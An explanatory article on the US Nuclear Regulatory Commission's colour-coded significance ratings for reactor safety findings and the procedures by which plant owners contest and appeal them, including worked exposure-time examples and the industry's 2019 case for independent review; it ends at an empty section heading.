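# Disputing and appealing regulators' significance ratings of safety findings

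## What a significance rating is and what follows from it

A significance rating is the grade a regulator gives a safety problem at a company it oversees, based on how much the problem matters to safety. Mine inspectors, bank examiners and nursing-home surveyors all give grades of this kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial power reactors, has an unusually explicit system. It grades each problem Green, White, Yellow or Red, and the colour determines how much extra inspection the reactor gets. For many problems, the NRC bases the colour on an estimate of how much the problem raised the chance of damage to the reactor core, so a company that disagrees can dispute the numbers. Nobody has an estimate of that quality for the safety of an artificial intelligence system, so a developer who disagreed with a grade would have to argue in some other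 way.

The NRC's system, the Reactor Oversight Process, began in April 2000. At least two resident inspectors work at every site, and teams from the regional offices visit. Licensees, the companies that hold the operating licences, also report performance figures every quarter, and these are colour-coded too.

### From a fault to a finding

A fault, such as a pump that will not run, becomes an inspection finding only if inspectors can identify a shortfall in the licensee's own performance that caused it and judge that shortfall to be more than minor. According to *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*, a news summary that Marlin (2026) reposted on an industry forum, an emergency feedwater pump at the South Carolina plant tripped on overspeed during a test in 2025 because a valve linkage was binding. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the linkage since 2017. The NRC rated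 the missing maintenance White, not the trip itself.

According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), machinery in a large plant sometimes fails even when the company has met every requirement. The NRC treats such failures as part of the plant's baseline risk, so it grades the shortfall in the company's performance rather than the failure itself. If the baseline failures look too serious to accept, the remedy is to change the requirements, since marking down the company would achieve nothing. Grading performance also gives inspectors something definite to check before they close a finding, such as whether the company has fixed its maintenance programme as well as its pump. The staff need only a reasonable judgement, not a rigorous root-cause study, to connect the shortfall to the failure, so a licensee can accept that the pump broke but deny that its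 own conduct was the cause.

The same principle applies to the calculation. Suppose three pieces of equipment are out of action at once, one because of a shortfall, one because of random failure and one for planned maintenance. The combination might be very dangerous, but the rating counts only the first and is calculated as if the other two were in their normal state. When two unrelated shortfalls overlap, the NRC grades each as if the other did not exist and leaves combining them to a later step.

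### The four colours

The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets out the procedure for choosing a colour. Its main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that the reactor core suffers damage. The rating depends on how much the shortfall increased this frequency, which engineers write as delta-CDF.

| Colour | Safety significance | Delta-CDF (per year) | What the NRC takes it to mean |
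|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | 1 in a million or less | Acceptable performance, objectives fully met |
| White | Low | Above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 | Acceptable, but outside the normal range of risk |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Still acceptable, with a significant loss of safety margin |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 | Possibly an unacceptable loss of safety margin |

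A parallel scale for the chance of a large early release of radioactivity has thresholds ten times lower. Until recently, NRC staff described White as "low to moderate" and Yellow as "substantial", and those words still appear in documents from 2025.

Many findings have no useful delta-CDF. A lapse in guarding the site, or a mistake in an emergency drill, does not change the chance of a pump failing. The staff rate these findings with flowcharts and fixed criteria, and one appendix to the procedure lets managers weigh qualitative factors where the other tools do not fit. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) reports a staff review of the 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 35 percent came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety, where the staff rely mainly on flowcharts.

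### How ten days can change a colour

Where the NRC does calculate, the length of time that the fault lasted (the exposure time) matters as much as its severity. The core damage frequency for the year is a weighted average: the raised figure applies for the fraction of the year when the fault was present, and the baseline applies for the rest. (The NRC prints the exposure fraction in both terms of its formula, evidently a slip, since its own text describes a weighted average.) Subtract the baseline and the sum reduces to this:

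delta-CDF = (frequency with the fault − baseline frequency) × (days of exposure ÷ 365)

For example, a fault might raise a plant's core damage frequency from a baseline of 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000, an increase of 4 in 100,000. If the fault lasted 90 days, delta-CDF is 4 in 100,000 × 90/365, or about 9.9 in a million, and the finding is White. If it lasted 100 days, delta-CDF is about 11 in a million, and the finding is Yellow. The rating changes from White to Yellow a little after day 91. The same fault would be Green if it lasted less than about nine days, and still Yellow if it lasted a whole year, at 40 in a million.

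Exposure time is easy to dispute because a standby pump can become unable to run weeks before anyone tries to start it. The NRC also counts repair time during which the equipment could not do its job, and the total can differ from the period the licensee had to report under other rules. A change in the severity estimate can also change the colour. If the exposure time stays at 100 days but the licensee persuades the NRC that the fault raised the core damage frequency only to 4.5 in 100,000, delta-CDF drops to 9.6 in a million, which is White again.

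The NRC argues that each band is wide enough to absorb this sort of variation in the assumptions. This is true in the middle of a band, where an estimate of 30 in a million can be wrong by almost a factor of three in either direction without changing colour. Near an edge, a small change in the assumptions can change the colour, so a licensee whose preliminary rating is just over a threshold has a strong reason to contest the inputs.

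When a shortfall directly causes an event, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown, analysts use a variant of the calculation that leaves out exposure time. They set the frequency of the event to one, since it happened, estimate how likely core damage was to follow, and subtract the baseline chance.

### The Action Matrix

The NRC uses the colours to sort plants into the columns of a table called the Action Matrix. The current version is in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

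| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing above Green, or only Whites that the licensee identified itself | Routine ("baseline") inspection |
| 2 | Any other White | A supplemental inspection of the licensee's analysis of causes; a middle manager meets the company |
| 3 | One Yellow | A broader supplemental inspection, including whether safety culture contributed; the regional head or a deputy meets senior management, normally in public |
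| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | The deepest supplemental inspection; a meeting with the commissioners, normally within six months; a formal letter fixing the company's commitments |
| 5 | A judgement that overall performance is unacceptable | An order to shut down |

In rare cases the head of the NRC's staff can approve more or less action than the column prescribes. Otherwise the NRC applies the table more or less mechanically, and the timing rules favour early dispute. A final rating takes effect from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors formally presented the problem to the licensee. The NRC gives the example of a plant whose old Yellow finding closes in the middle of the first quarter, while a new finding from March becomes a final Yellow in June. The new rating counts from 1 January, so it overlaps with the old one and the plant belongs in Column 4, even though the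 first problem was over before the second rating was settled. The plant stays there until it has satisfied the inspectors and met its written commitments. An appeal does not suspend a rating, which counts until the staff tell the licensee in writing that they have changed it.

Extra inspection costs the licensee money. Under the NRC's fee rules, as Gavrilas explains, inspectors who work away from their home site charge their time to the plant they are visiting. The licensee also pays for its own analysis of causes and, in Column 4, for an outside assessment of its safety culture. Even after the plant leaves Column 4, the NRC may spend up to 200 more hours on direct follow-up inspection over two years. By comparison, the entire baseline programme took 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site before the 2026 cuts, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process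 Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the head of the NRC's staff.

A rating can also bring bad publicity. The NRC posts each plant's column on its website. When a security problem moves a plant to a higher column, the agency also notifies the state governor at Column 2, and Congress and the Department of Homeland Security from Column 3 on. Power Magazine reported that during the 2019 debate on reforming the system, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, listed an end to press releases about White findings among its high-priority requests. Companies evidently found even White, the lowest colour above Green, embarrassing. Leaving the top category also sets a plant apart, since Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* put 90 of the 95 reactors in that category for 2025 and the other five in the second.

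### What changed in 2026

Before this year, a White counted in the Action Matrix regardless of who found it, and three Whites in one broad area of performance put a plant in Column 3, as a single Yellow did. On 26 January 2026 the commissioners decided that Whites that licensees identify themselves would no longer enter the matrix, though inspectors would still check the repair, and that several Whites would no longer add up to Column 3 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The staff added the changes to the manual in May, according to an NRC change notice.

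The argument for the first change is that a company expecting some credit has more reason to look for problems before a safety system is needed. Gavrilas estimated that licensees had identified roughly 20 percent of the Whites in the ten-year review, but this figure is uncertain because old inspection reports often don't make clear who identified the problem. The main evidence for the second change was that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015.

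That fact can support either side. Crowell voted against the second change, arguing in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that a threshold nobody crosses may be working as intended. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, thought the change premature because giving credit for self-identified Whites would already leave fewer Whites to add up. The NRC's own design also creates a difficulty. The staff grade overlapping findings separately on the understanding that the Action Matrix will add them up, but the matrix no longer does this for Whites. Two or three moderate weaknesses that would be worse in combination can therefore each be treated as a single White. The staff could still ask for a deviation, but only if somebody noticed the combination.

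In a second decision, on 25 March, the commissioners approved a smaller baseline programme. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction in baseline hours at 38 percent, counting steps taken in 2025 and cuts then still pending for security inspections. (Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* applies the 38 percent to safety inspections alone and reports a separate 50 percent cut to security inspections.) A 38 percent cut to King's 2,012 hours leaves about 1,250. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* puts the peak, from 2007 to 2012, near 2,400. The memorandum for the March decision, *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), moves the large engineering inspection to once every three years. Inspectors will also write up fewer Green findings because the bar for "more than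 minor" has risen.

King justified the cuts by citing the industry's record. Events that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage fell by about 60 percent over 25 years, and the average yearly number of findings above Green has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before. Part of the drop in findings reflects looser counting, since the NRC had re-evaluated its security thresholds in the meantime, though King attributes much of it to modifications that made equipment failures less risky. Crowell approved the March package but warned that an unknown share of shortfalls will now appear only in companies' internal records.

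A White finding now has milder consequences for a licensee. If the company found the problem itself, a White no longer moves the plant to another column. Otherwise, the plant goes to Column 2 for a supplemental inspection, and further Whites will not move it higher. The difference in consequences between White and Yellow has therefore grown. In the worked example, 90 days of exposure (White) now puts the plant in Column 2 at worst, while 100 days (Yellow) puts it in Column 3 even if the licensee found the fault, apart from a narrow exception for old design errors. The March cuts probably make a White matter slightly more, because a supplemental inspection stands out more when there is less routine inspection.

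Some of the argument has moved from a finding's colour to who found the problem, which Gavrilas had listed among the drawbacks. Riti (2026), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute in May in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, asks the NRC to widen its definition of "licensee-identified". At present, a finding revealed by a radiation alarm on a worker's dosimeter counts as "self-revealed" and earns no credit. Riti argues that it should earn credit because the company chose the device, set the alarm level and trained the worker to respond. A pump that fails outright when tested, as at V.C. Summer, would still count as self-revealed under the industry's wording.

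## How a reactor owner contests an NRC rating, step by step

While a rating is preliminary, the licensee can present almost any evidence or argument to the NRC. Once the rating is final, the licensee can appeal only on narrow grounds, and only if it responded to the preliminary rating.

An invented case, with figures from the worked example above, illustrates the steps. A standby pump fails a routine test, and inspectors blame poor maintenance. The pump last passed the test 180 days earlier, and the repair takes two days. Without the pump, the plant's core damage frequency is higher by 4 in 100,000 a year.

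### The early review board

Inspectors start with screening questions, which can be enough to rate a simple problem Green. Otherwise, the regional office normally convenes an Inspection Finding Review Board. According to the NRC's *Inspection Finding Review Board* (2023), a senior manager chairs the board, and the other members are the lead inspector, a senior reactor analyst (a specialist in risk calculation), the branch chiefs responsible for the plant and the inspection, and an enforcement specialist. Headquarters staff attend only if the region wants them. The NRC reissued this procedure in April 2026, so some details may have changed.

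The board agrees on the wording of the performance shortfall, how it led to the failure, and who will do the risk analysis and by when. It does not choose a colour, and it can leave open which regulation, if any, the company broke. The chair then calls senior managers at the plant to explain the outcome and remains their main contact.

The licensee does not sit on the board, but the staff's worksheet has a space for the licensee's position. A licensee that denies causing the failure has good reason to say so at this stage, because the staff reuse the board's wording in the review panel and the inspection report. The NRC warns staff that changing the wording later is likely to take time and effort.

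The worksheet also records the exposure time. When nobody knows when the equipment stopped working, analysts take half the time since it was last shown to work and add the full repair time. For the hypothetical pump, that gives 90 plus 2, or 92 days. Delta-CDF comes to about 10.1 in a million, which is just inside Yellow.

### The review panel

A senior reactor analyst carries out the detailed risk evaluation, and another qualified analyst checks it. The case then goes to the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel. No finding can receive a colour above Green without this panel, and the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026) gives it four voting members:

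- the sponsor, a manager from the office that made the finding and normally the person who chaired the early board
- a manager from the Division of Reactor Oversight, which runs the inspection programme from headquarters
- a technical manager from the headquarters division that covers the subject, which for a failed pump is the Division of Risk Assessment
- a manager from the Office of Enforcement

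All four voters work for the NRC, and each votes on both the finding's colour and the enforcement action. The sponsor who brings the case is one of the four.

The panel decides by consensus, which means that every member must "at least generally" accept the result, though members may still have reservations. The director of the Division of Reactor Oversight, or a designee, judges whether the panel has reached consensus. If it has not, each member writes a one-page statement of the disagreement and the panel meets again, typically within two weeks. If the members still disagree, the matter goes to the deputy office directors and the deputy regional administrator, and after that to the heads of the offices and the region.

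If all the panel members already agree on a White rating and the case is not novel or complicated, the sponsor can collect their agreement by email. Yellow and Red proposals always need a meeting. For unusually complex findings, or where the staff want to use the appendix for weighing qualitative factors, the panel normally holds an extra meeting at the start to approve the method.

Analysts must show the panel how much the result changes under other reasonable assumptions. If the invented pump broke just before the failed test, the exposure was only the two days of repair and the finding is Green. If it broke just after the last successful test, the exposure was 182 days and delta-CDF is about 20 in a million, well into Yellow. The halving rule gives an exposure of 92 days, and the panel in this example settles on a preliminary Yellow.

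The panel can issue a preliminary rating of "greater than Green", without specifying a colour, if the staff lack the information to make reasonable assumptions and the colour could therefore shift across several thresholds. The staff must then state in the letter what information they need. If the panel concludes that a finding is Green, that decision is final.

### The preliminary letter and the choice call

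The NRC regional office sends the licensee a preliminary letter with enough detail to follow the staff's reasoning and, where useful, specific questions. The office does not send the panel's worksheets, so the licensee cannot tell from the letter whether the panel members disagreed.

Since May 2026 the sponsor has been able to make a "choice call", which can replace the preliminary letter. The sponsor phones the licensee, explains that the NRC needs no more information, and asks whether the company wants a conference or a written reply. If it wants either, the region sends the preliminary letter as usual. If it wants neither, the staff go straight to the final rating and record that the licensee agreed to it on the call. The previous version of the procedure, the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2025), had no such call. The NRC describes the 2026 changes in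 its revision history only as minor updates connected with the rules for screening out minor problems.

When nobody disputes a White finding, the call probably saves some weeks. But the company must decide whether to respond before it has the staff's written reasoning, and it gives up the right to appeal if it declines. NRC analysts reduce this risk by talking often with plant staff while they work out the preliminary rating.

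### Conference or written reply

After receiving a preliminary letter, the licensee has ten days to tell the NRC how it will respond and 40 days to complete the response. It can preserve its right to appeal through either a regulatory conference or a written reply. Once the preliminary rating is public, informal discussion of the merits stops. The licensee then has to put new information on the docket, the NRC's official file for the plant, or present it at the conference.

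A licensee that chooses a conference should file its technical material at least seven days ahead. NRC staff first explain the finding and the assumptions behind the rating, and the licensee then explains where it agrees and disagrees. Every panel member needed for the final decision must take part, in person or remotely. Before the meeting ends, the staff withdraw to decide whether they need anything more. The public can watch and record but cannot join in, although staff answer their questions afterwards. Conferences on security findings are closed to the public.

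At this stage, the NRC's suggested opening remarks have the presiding official invite the licensee to dispute both the facts and the assumptions behind the preliminary rating. The owner of the hypothetical pump might produce a log showing that operators ran it successfully 20 days after the last test. That would shorten the unknown period from 180 days to 160, cut the exposure to 82 days, and lower delta-CDF to 9.0 in a million, which is White. The owner might also argue that halving the interval was wrong for this kind of failure, perhaps because the part wore out slowly and failed near the end.

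The company must also tell the staff about any unfinished analysis and when it will arrive. The staff do not have to wait for it indefinitely. They decide on the "best available information", which the NRC defines as information that is accessible, applicable and ready to use at the time of the review. They might wait for a test report due in two weeks, but they would not delay a rating because the company promised to run a long series of tests.

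### The panel's second look and the final letter

The regional staff review what the company has provided and send the panel members a summary. If the staff propose to change the colour or the violation, the panel meets again to approve the change. If they propose no change, the company may get its final rating without another formal panel meeting. The procedure is inconsistent about a drop to Green, since one passage makes the panel meeting optional and another requires one for every proposed change. A preliminary "greater than Green" rating always goes back to the panel, because its specific colour is still undecided.

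If the company declines to respond to a preliminary White, Yellow or Red rating and the NRC staff propose no change, the rating becomes final.

The region then issues the final letter, though headquarters must also agree to it for Yellow and Red findings. If the company argued its case at a conference, the staff must explain in the letter why they did not adopt its views. Once they have given written reasons, the company cannot appeal over modelling assumptions.

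In 2020 the NRC set a goal of finishing this process within 255 days of identifying the problem. It allows 120 days to reach the exit meeting, where inspectors formally present the problem, another 45 to issue the preliminary rating, and 90 more to reach the final one. If the licensee takes its full 40 days to respond, the staff have about 50 left to consider the response and write the letter. The goal does not bind the NRC in individual cases, and the staff accept that complex findings may take longer.

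### The appeal

NRC (2024) sets out a separate procedure for appeals, which took effect on 22 November 2024. The licensee has 30 calendar days from the date of the final letter to appeal in writing to the regional administrator or to the director of the headquarters office responsible for the inspection. That official has 30 days to decide whether the appeal qualifies for review. A refusal, unlike an acceptance, also needs the agreement of the head of the NRC's reactor office, and it must explain which criteria the appeal failed and why.

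To qualify, the company must have attended a conference or replied in writing, and its argument must fit one of three grounds.

The broadest ground for appeal is that the staff departed from their own guidance or did not justify the rating. The NRC makes a large exception for the staff's choice of assumptions in the risk model, which a licensee cannot appeal if the staff documented their reasons where the licensee had offered a different view.

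A licensee can also appeal if the staff did not consider actual, verifiable equipment, procedures or plant configurations. The licensee must have pointed these out at the conference or in writing before the rating became final.

Finally, a licensee can submit information that was not available at the conference. The licensee must have told the staff that it was working on this information, by the end of the conference or in its written reply, and must have delivered it within an agreed period.

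In the invented case, suppose the company said at the conference that a pipe connects the failed pump's system to a second pump, and that it has a written procedure for using the pipe. If the staff ignored the pipe, they left out a plant fact, and the company can appeal. Suppose instead that the staff included the pipe but assumed operators would fail to connect it one time in five, while the company's analysis assumed one in twenty. This dispute is about a modelling assumption, and the company cannot appeal if the staff explained their figure.

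The NRC does not define "modelling assumptions" in the appeal procedure. The closest thing to a definition is in the review panel's worksheet, which gives examples of influential assumptions: exposure time, common-cause failures, credit for recovering a failed function, human error and the frequency of events that start an accident. If the staff apply the exception the same way, the halving rule that put the pump in Yellow probably cannot be appealed either.

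### Who decides an appeal

If the appeal qualifies, the same regional administrator or office director names an appeal panel. The panel must include at least two technical experts in the area concerned and an enforcement specialist. The experts should have experience in risk analysis. Typically, one comes from the region that issued the rating and the other from headquarters. Only one member of the panel has to be new to the case. The agency's lawyers may also take part.

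The company can ask for a public meeting, which should take place within 15 days of the company learning that the NRC has accepted its appeal. At the meeting, it should present only material that was in its appeal letter. The panel uses only docketed or otherwise public documents, and can recommend leaving the rating alone, keeping the same colour with a fuller justification, or changing the rating.

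The panel can also recommend a higher rating. A licensee that appeals a rating near the top of the White band, say at 9 in a million, runs some risk of ending up with a Yellow.

The appeal panel reports to the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel, the same body that approved the rating, although its members may differ. The regional administrator and the head of the reactor office then jointly decide the outcome, with the agreement of the director of enforcement. For security and emergency preparedness findings, the head of the office for those subjects also takes part. The owner cannot appeal further within the Significance Determination Process.

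The NRC allows 45 days from accepting an appeal to issuing the written result. The steps after the appeal panel reports can take up to 20 working days, or about four weeks. If they took that long, the panel would have about 17 days for its review, with only about two left after a public meeting held on the last permitted day. Including the time to file and the time to decide on acceptance, a full appeal lasts up to 105 days. A case that used all 255 days before the final letter could run for 360 days, ending close to a year after the pump failed its test.

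### How the appeal rules have changed

The NRC first issued an appeal procedure in April 2000. The table traces the procedure from its 2002 text onward, using the NRC's revision history for the later years.

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Two grounds, with modelling assumptions already excluded. Ten business days to file, and 15 for the whole answer. A further route to the NRC's Executive Director for Operations, who heads the staff |
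| 2005 | Emphasis that the NRC need not consider new information after the final rating |
| 2008 | More detail on prerequisites. 30 days for the NRC to decide on acceptance and 30 more to finish. Appeal panel reports to the review panel; joint sign-off by the region and headquarters |
| 2011 | Late information due within a reasonable period that the staff and the licensee agree |
| 2018 | Clearer rules on what the staff must write when they refuse an appeal |
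| 2021 | Clarified the chance of a public meeting once the NRC accepts an appeal; formal list of who must agree to the letters |
| 2024 | Time to decide an accepted appeal raised from 30 days to 45. Five more days to schedule the public meeting. Clearer wording for licensees that accept the preliminary rating |

The 2021 changes followed an exchange with the industry. For background, the NRC's *Change Notice 21-006* (2021) refers readers to the agency's reply to a letter from the Nuclear Energy Institute. Those changes partly led to the 2024 revision, because the staff wanted more time now that a public meeting might fall in the middle of their review.

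The 2008 revision probably narrowed the grounds for appeal. NRC (2002) already excluded modelling disputes in almost the same words, but only if the staff had documented their justification. The exclusion now requires that documentation only where the licensee offered a different view.

The ground about plant facts has also become tighter. In 2002 a company could appeal because the staff had not considered actual equipment or procedures, as long as the issue was already on the docket. It did not have to show that it had raised the point itself before the final rating. New information had a separate, more generous route. A company that discovered facts not previously available could send them to the regional administrator without having given advance notice, and the region would reply in writing, either changing the rating or upholding it. Today new information is itself a ground for appeal,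 which raises the number of grounds from two to three, but a company can no longer use the earlier route for information it did not foresee at the conference.

The revision history does not date these changes precisely. The 2005 entry covers new information, and the 2008 entry covers a broader rewrite with more detail on how to consider appeals. Entries from 2011 on list no change to the grounds except the timetable for late information. The changes therefore probably date from 2008, though some may date from 2005. One restriction is firmly dated to January 2008, when the NRC added a caveat to the review panel's procedure about the appeal rights of licensees that neither request a conference nor reply in writing. These licensees now have no appeal.

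Other changes since 2002 have no clear date. Licensees now have 30 calendar days to file instead of ten business days, and they can no longer appeal to the Executive Director. The 2002 procedure called for reasoning clear enough for a knowledgeable reader to reconstruct, while the current one asks for a final letter that "broadly responds" to what the licensee provided. By NRC (2011), the opening paragraph included a warning to staff not to let an appeal become "a protracted review requiring extensive staff resources". The 2002 version had no such warning, and the NRC kept it in 2024.

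As of 28 August 2026, the NRC had reissued the main chapter on significance ratings and the procedures for the early board and the review panel, but it had not revised the appeal procedure that year, according to the contents list of its inspection manual (NRC, 2026). The 2024 appeal rules therefore still apply, alongside a choice call that was added later.

### While the appeal is pending

A rating under appeal still counts in the Action Matrix. According to the NRC, the region should normally announce any change of column in the final letter or within two weeks of it. The owner in the invented pump example would then be in Column 3 before its 30 days to appeal ran out, and could be preparing for a supplemental inspection of a finding it still disputed.

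### Denying the violation

Contesting a finding's colour is different from denying a violation, which is a breach of a legal requirement. Many findings involve a violation, but the NRC can issue a finding where the company broke no regulation, for example because it fell short of a standard it had set for itself.

A 2024 NRC inspection report on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania includes the agency's standard wording on how to contest a violation. A licensee that disputes a violation, or its significance or severity, should write within 30 days of the report and give the basis for its denial. The letter goes to the NRC's document desk, with copies to the regional administrator, the director of enforcement and the resident inspector. A company can respond the same way if it disagrees with a finding not tied to any regulation. In these letters, a company is not limited to the three grounds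 for a formal appeal, and it can dispute a Green finding, which the formal appeal does not cover.

At a regulatory conference, the company can dispute both the significance of the finding, which the NRC rates by colour, and the apparent violation. The NRC has the company address the significance first and then say whether it accepts the apparent violation.

Winning the dispute over the violation does not settle the dispute over the rating, or vice versa. Suppose the pump's owner showed that the regulation in the notice did not apply to its maintenance programme. The staff could cite a different requirement or standard for the same shortfall, and the Yellow rating could stand. Under the NRC's assessment rules, the new citation would not change the date from which the finding counts. If the owner instead got the rating reduced to Green, the violation could remain on the record as "non-cited",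 the NRC's usual label for violations of very low significance that the company has taken steps to correct.

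## The NRC's case for a narrow appeal and the industry's case for an independent one

An appeal rarely gives a company a second hearing on the merits of its rating. The NRC intends this because it wants ratings settled soon enough for inspectors to act on them. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), wants a senior official who had no part in the rating to be able to review the whole case.

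### Why the NRC keeps appeals narrow

The NRC rates findings to decide where to send its inspectors. For that purpose, a roughly correct estimate within a few months is more useful than a precise one a year later. In its appeal manual, the NRC gives this as the reason for keeping appeals short. The NRC also assumes that its staff have already heard and answered the company's evidence before an appeal, so a second hearing would mostly repeat the first.

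The NRC does not explain in the manual why it bars disputes about modelling assumptions, but the likely reason is that every risk estimate contains choices on which competent analysts differ. In the invented pump case, these include the halved interval and the one-in-five chance of operator error. A company can nearly always find an analyst with a lower estimate. If it could appeal over each such choice, many ratings close to a threshold would go to a second review, and the staff would have to defend a screening estimate as if it were evidence at a trial.

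The NRC also debates modelling with the industry outside individual cases. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Monthly Public Meeting* (Govan, 2019) describes a one-year pilot that let licensees justify unusual defences against common-cause failure, where one cause disables several machines at once. NRC researchers also held a workshop that December on estimating human error with the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. This approach can settle a method for every plant, but it does little for a company whose rating is already final, because a better method agreed a year later comes long after the company's 30 days to appeal.

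At the same meeting, industry representatives objected to how a revised rating procedure would treat faults in FLEX, the portable backup equipment that plants acquired after the Fukushima accident. According to Govan, the staff answered that companies seeking credit for the equipment's safety benefits should expect regulatory action if they do not look after it properly. NEI later asked the agency to suspend the revision, a request the NRC acknowledged in its *Response to Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning Treatment of FLEX* (2020). The industry can therefore dispute the method in general, but not as a way to reopen a particular rating.

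### What the Inspector General found in 2016

From February to June 2016, the NRC's internal watchdog conducted an audit to assess how consistently the agency rates reactor safety findings. Its auditors read procedures, self-assessments and data on timing and staffing, and interviewed staff and managers at headquarters and in every region. They did not re-rate a sample of findings, so the audit provides evidence about the NRC's controls but little evidence about whether the colour ratings were right.

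The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Significance Determination Process for Reactor Safety* (2016) found that staff charged about 13,000 hours to rating work in 2014. That is more than six times the yearly baseline inspection programme at a typical two-reactor site before the 2026 cuts, and it excludes branch chiefs and division directors, who did not charge their time to this work. Total hours had risen since 2001 although the number of findings had fallen. These figures support the NRC's argument that it lacks the staff time for another round of review. But the audit also found that the agency did not know how many hours each step took, so it could hardly have known how much of the total came from disputes with licensees.

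The auditors also criticised the screening questions. Inspectors and managers told them that the safety objectives in the questions were so broad that almost any shortfall could count as "more than minor". This means that whether a licensee receives a finding at all, before anyone grades it, could depend on who did the inspecting.

The auditors' last finding bears most directly on appeals. The NRC's rules required an independent auditor to check every finding above Green, so that the agency could be confident its ratings were predictable and repeatable. In its self-assessment for 2015, the agency reported that all of them were reasonably justifiable, "as verified by an independent auditor using available documentation". But the managers responsible could not produce any record of those checks. Some staff had never heard of the requirement, and others could not say whether the checks had been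 done or by whom.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General made four recommendations: set clear expectations for each person's part in the process, clarify the screening questions, make sure the independent audits happen, and document them. Managers broadly agreed. The NRC reissued the screening guidance in December 2019 with each worked example tied to a particular question, and Baker (2020), in *Status of Recommendations*, closed the last recommendation in March 2020. The commissioners have since changed the "more than minor" test again. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* quotes the agency as expecting the change to bring more clarity and consistency.

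Restoring the audits does not give a company anything like an appeal. If an auditor cannot justify a rating, the remedy in the NRC's rules is to change the programme, and the rules, as the Inspector General's staff describe them, do not mention correcting the rating.

### What the industry asked for in 2019

Uhle (2019), then a vice president of NEI, put the industry's case in *Request for Changes to the Significance Determination Appeal Process*, a letter to the head of the NRC's reactor office. The main complaint is that the official responsible for a rating also receives the appeal against it. Uhle finds this hard to reconcile with the NRC's own Principles of Good Regulation, which call for "objective, unbiased assessments of all information".

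Another complaint is that none of the three grounds for appeal lets a company argue that the staff weighed the evidence badly. Uhle thinks a company is most likely to qualify for an appeal by offering new information, but a sensible company will already have presented everything it has at the conference, so the better prepared it was, the less it can add on appeal. Uhle searched the public record and found no appeal that had changed a rating.

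According to the letter, Duke Energy appealed a rating at its Oconee plant in South Carolina in May 2007 and complained that the NRC had pushed for faster ratings without allowing for information that arrived late. In November the agency said it was considering the point, and in January 2008 it issued the tighter rules. Uhle suspects a connection but notes that the public record does not explain the change. Uhle's footnotes support the suspicion. The NRC had let Duke appeal a second time because the company showed that its new information was still being developed during the first appeal. The present rule on new information applies nearly the same test, so Duke's case may have supplied the wording that the industry now finds too strict.

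Finally, Uhle objects that the appeal rules are in a chapter of the inspection manual, which a division director or deputy can approve. Comparable procedures are in management directives, which often need the agreement of the Executive Director for Operations and sometimes go to the commissioners. The argument is stronger than it looks because the NRC's Division of Reactor Oversight issues the appeal chapter and also has a manager voting on every review panel, so it writes the rules for challenging decisions it helps make. The commissioners provide some check, since *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Monthly Public Meeting* (Govan, 2020) refers to criteria under which staff must notify them of changes to reactor oversight or ask for their approval.

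Uhle asked for four changes:

- a reviewer free to reassess everything that the review panel had seen
- a second appeal to the Executive Director, or a single appeal straight to that office
- a chance to argue in writing and in person
- a management directive to hold the rules

### The backfit appeal as a model

The industry already had a working example inside the NRC, the appeal process for backfits. A backfit is a new or changed requirement, or a new staff interpretation of an old one, that the NRC imposes on an existing plant. A licensee can argue that a backfit is unjustified, or that a demand is a backfit when the staff say it isn't. According to Uhle, the first appeal goes to the responsible office director or regional administrator, much as it does for a rating. If that fails, the licensee can appeal to the Executive Director, who can appoint an independent panel and faces no set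 limits on the evidence or issues. Under the NRC directive on backfits, the Executive Director can also modify a proposed backfit without an appeal.

Exelon used this route for its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. In 2015, after about two years of work, NRC staff ordered the company to address a weakness in the plants' safety analysis, which relied on certain valves closing again after water passes through them. The staff had accepted that analysis in earlier licensing decisions. Exelon appealed to the head of the reactor office and lost. It then appealed to the Executive Director, who ruled in its favour in September 2016 because the staff were applying a new interpretation of the requirements to plants the agency had already approved.

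This is good evidence for the industry's main point. The company lost in the office that had issued the order and won one level up. If appeals had ended at the first level, as they do for ratings, the order would have stood.

The case is weaker evidence for opening risk estimates to appeal. The dispute turned largely on what the staff had accepted years before, which a reviewer can check in the files. A reviewer can't look up the true chance that an operator will fail to connect a pump. The two appeals took 11 months, compared with at most 105 days for an appeal over a rating, and they did not end the argument, since staff returned to the evaluation about a year later. The agency also withdrew a guidance document that had been public since 2005. Miranda (2019), a critic of the outcome, asked for the reasons under the Freedom of Information Act and received a copy in which the NRC had blacked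 out 18 of 19 staff positions.

Uhle describes backfits and ratings as "not entirely dissimilar", since either can force a company to change its plant or procedures. The comparison fits Red findings, which bring written commitments, much better than White ones. A regulation also governs backfits. The NRC's *Management of Backfitting, Forward Fitting, Issue Finality, and Information Requests* (2019), approved about three weeks after Uhle's letter, commits the staff to justify each backfit under the agency's regulations. A licensee appealing a backfit can therefore argue that the staff broke a binding rule, whereas one appealing a rating can cite only the staff's own manual.

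### What the NRC granted and refused

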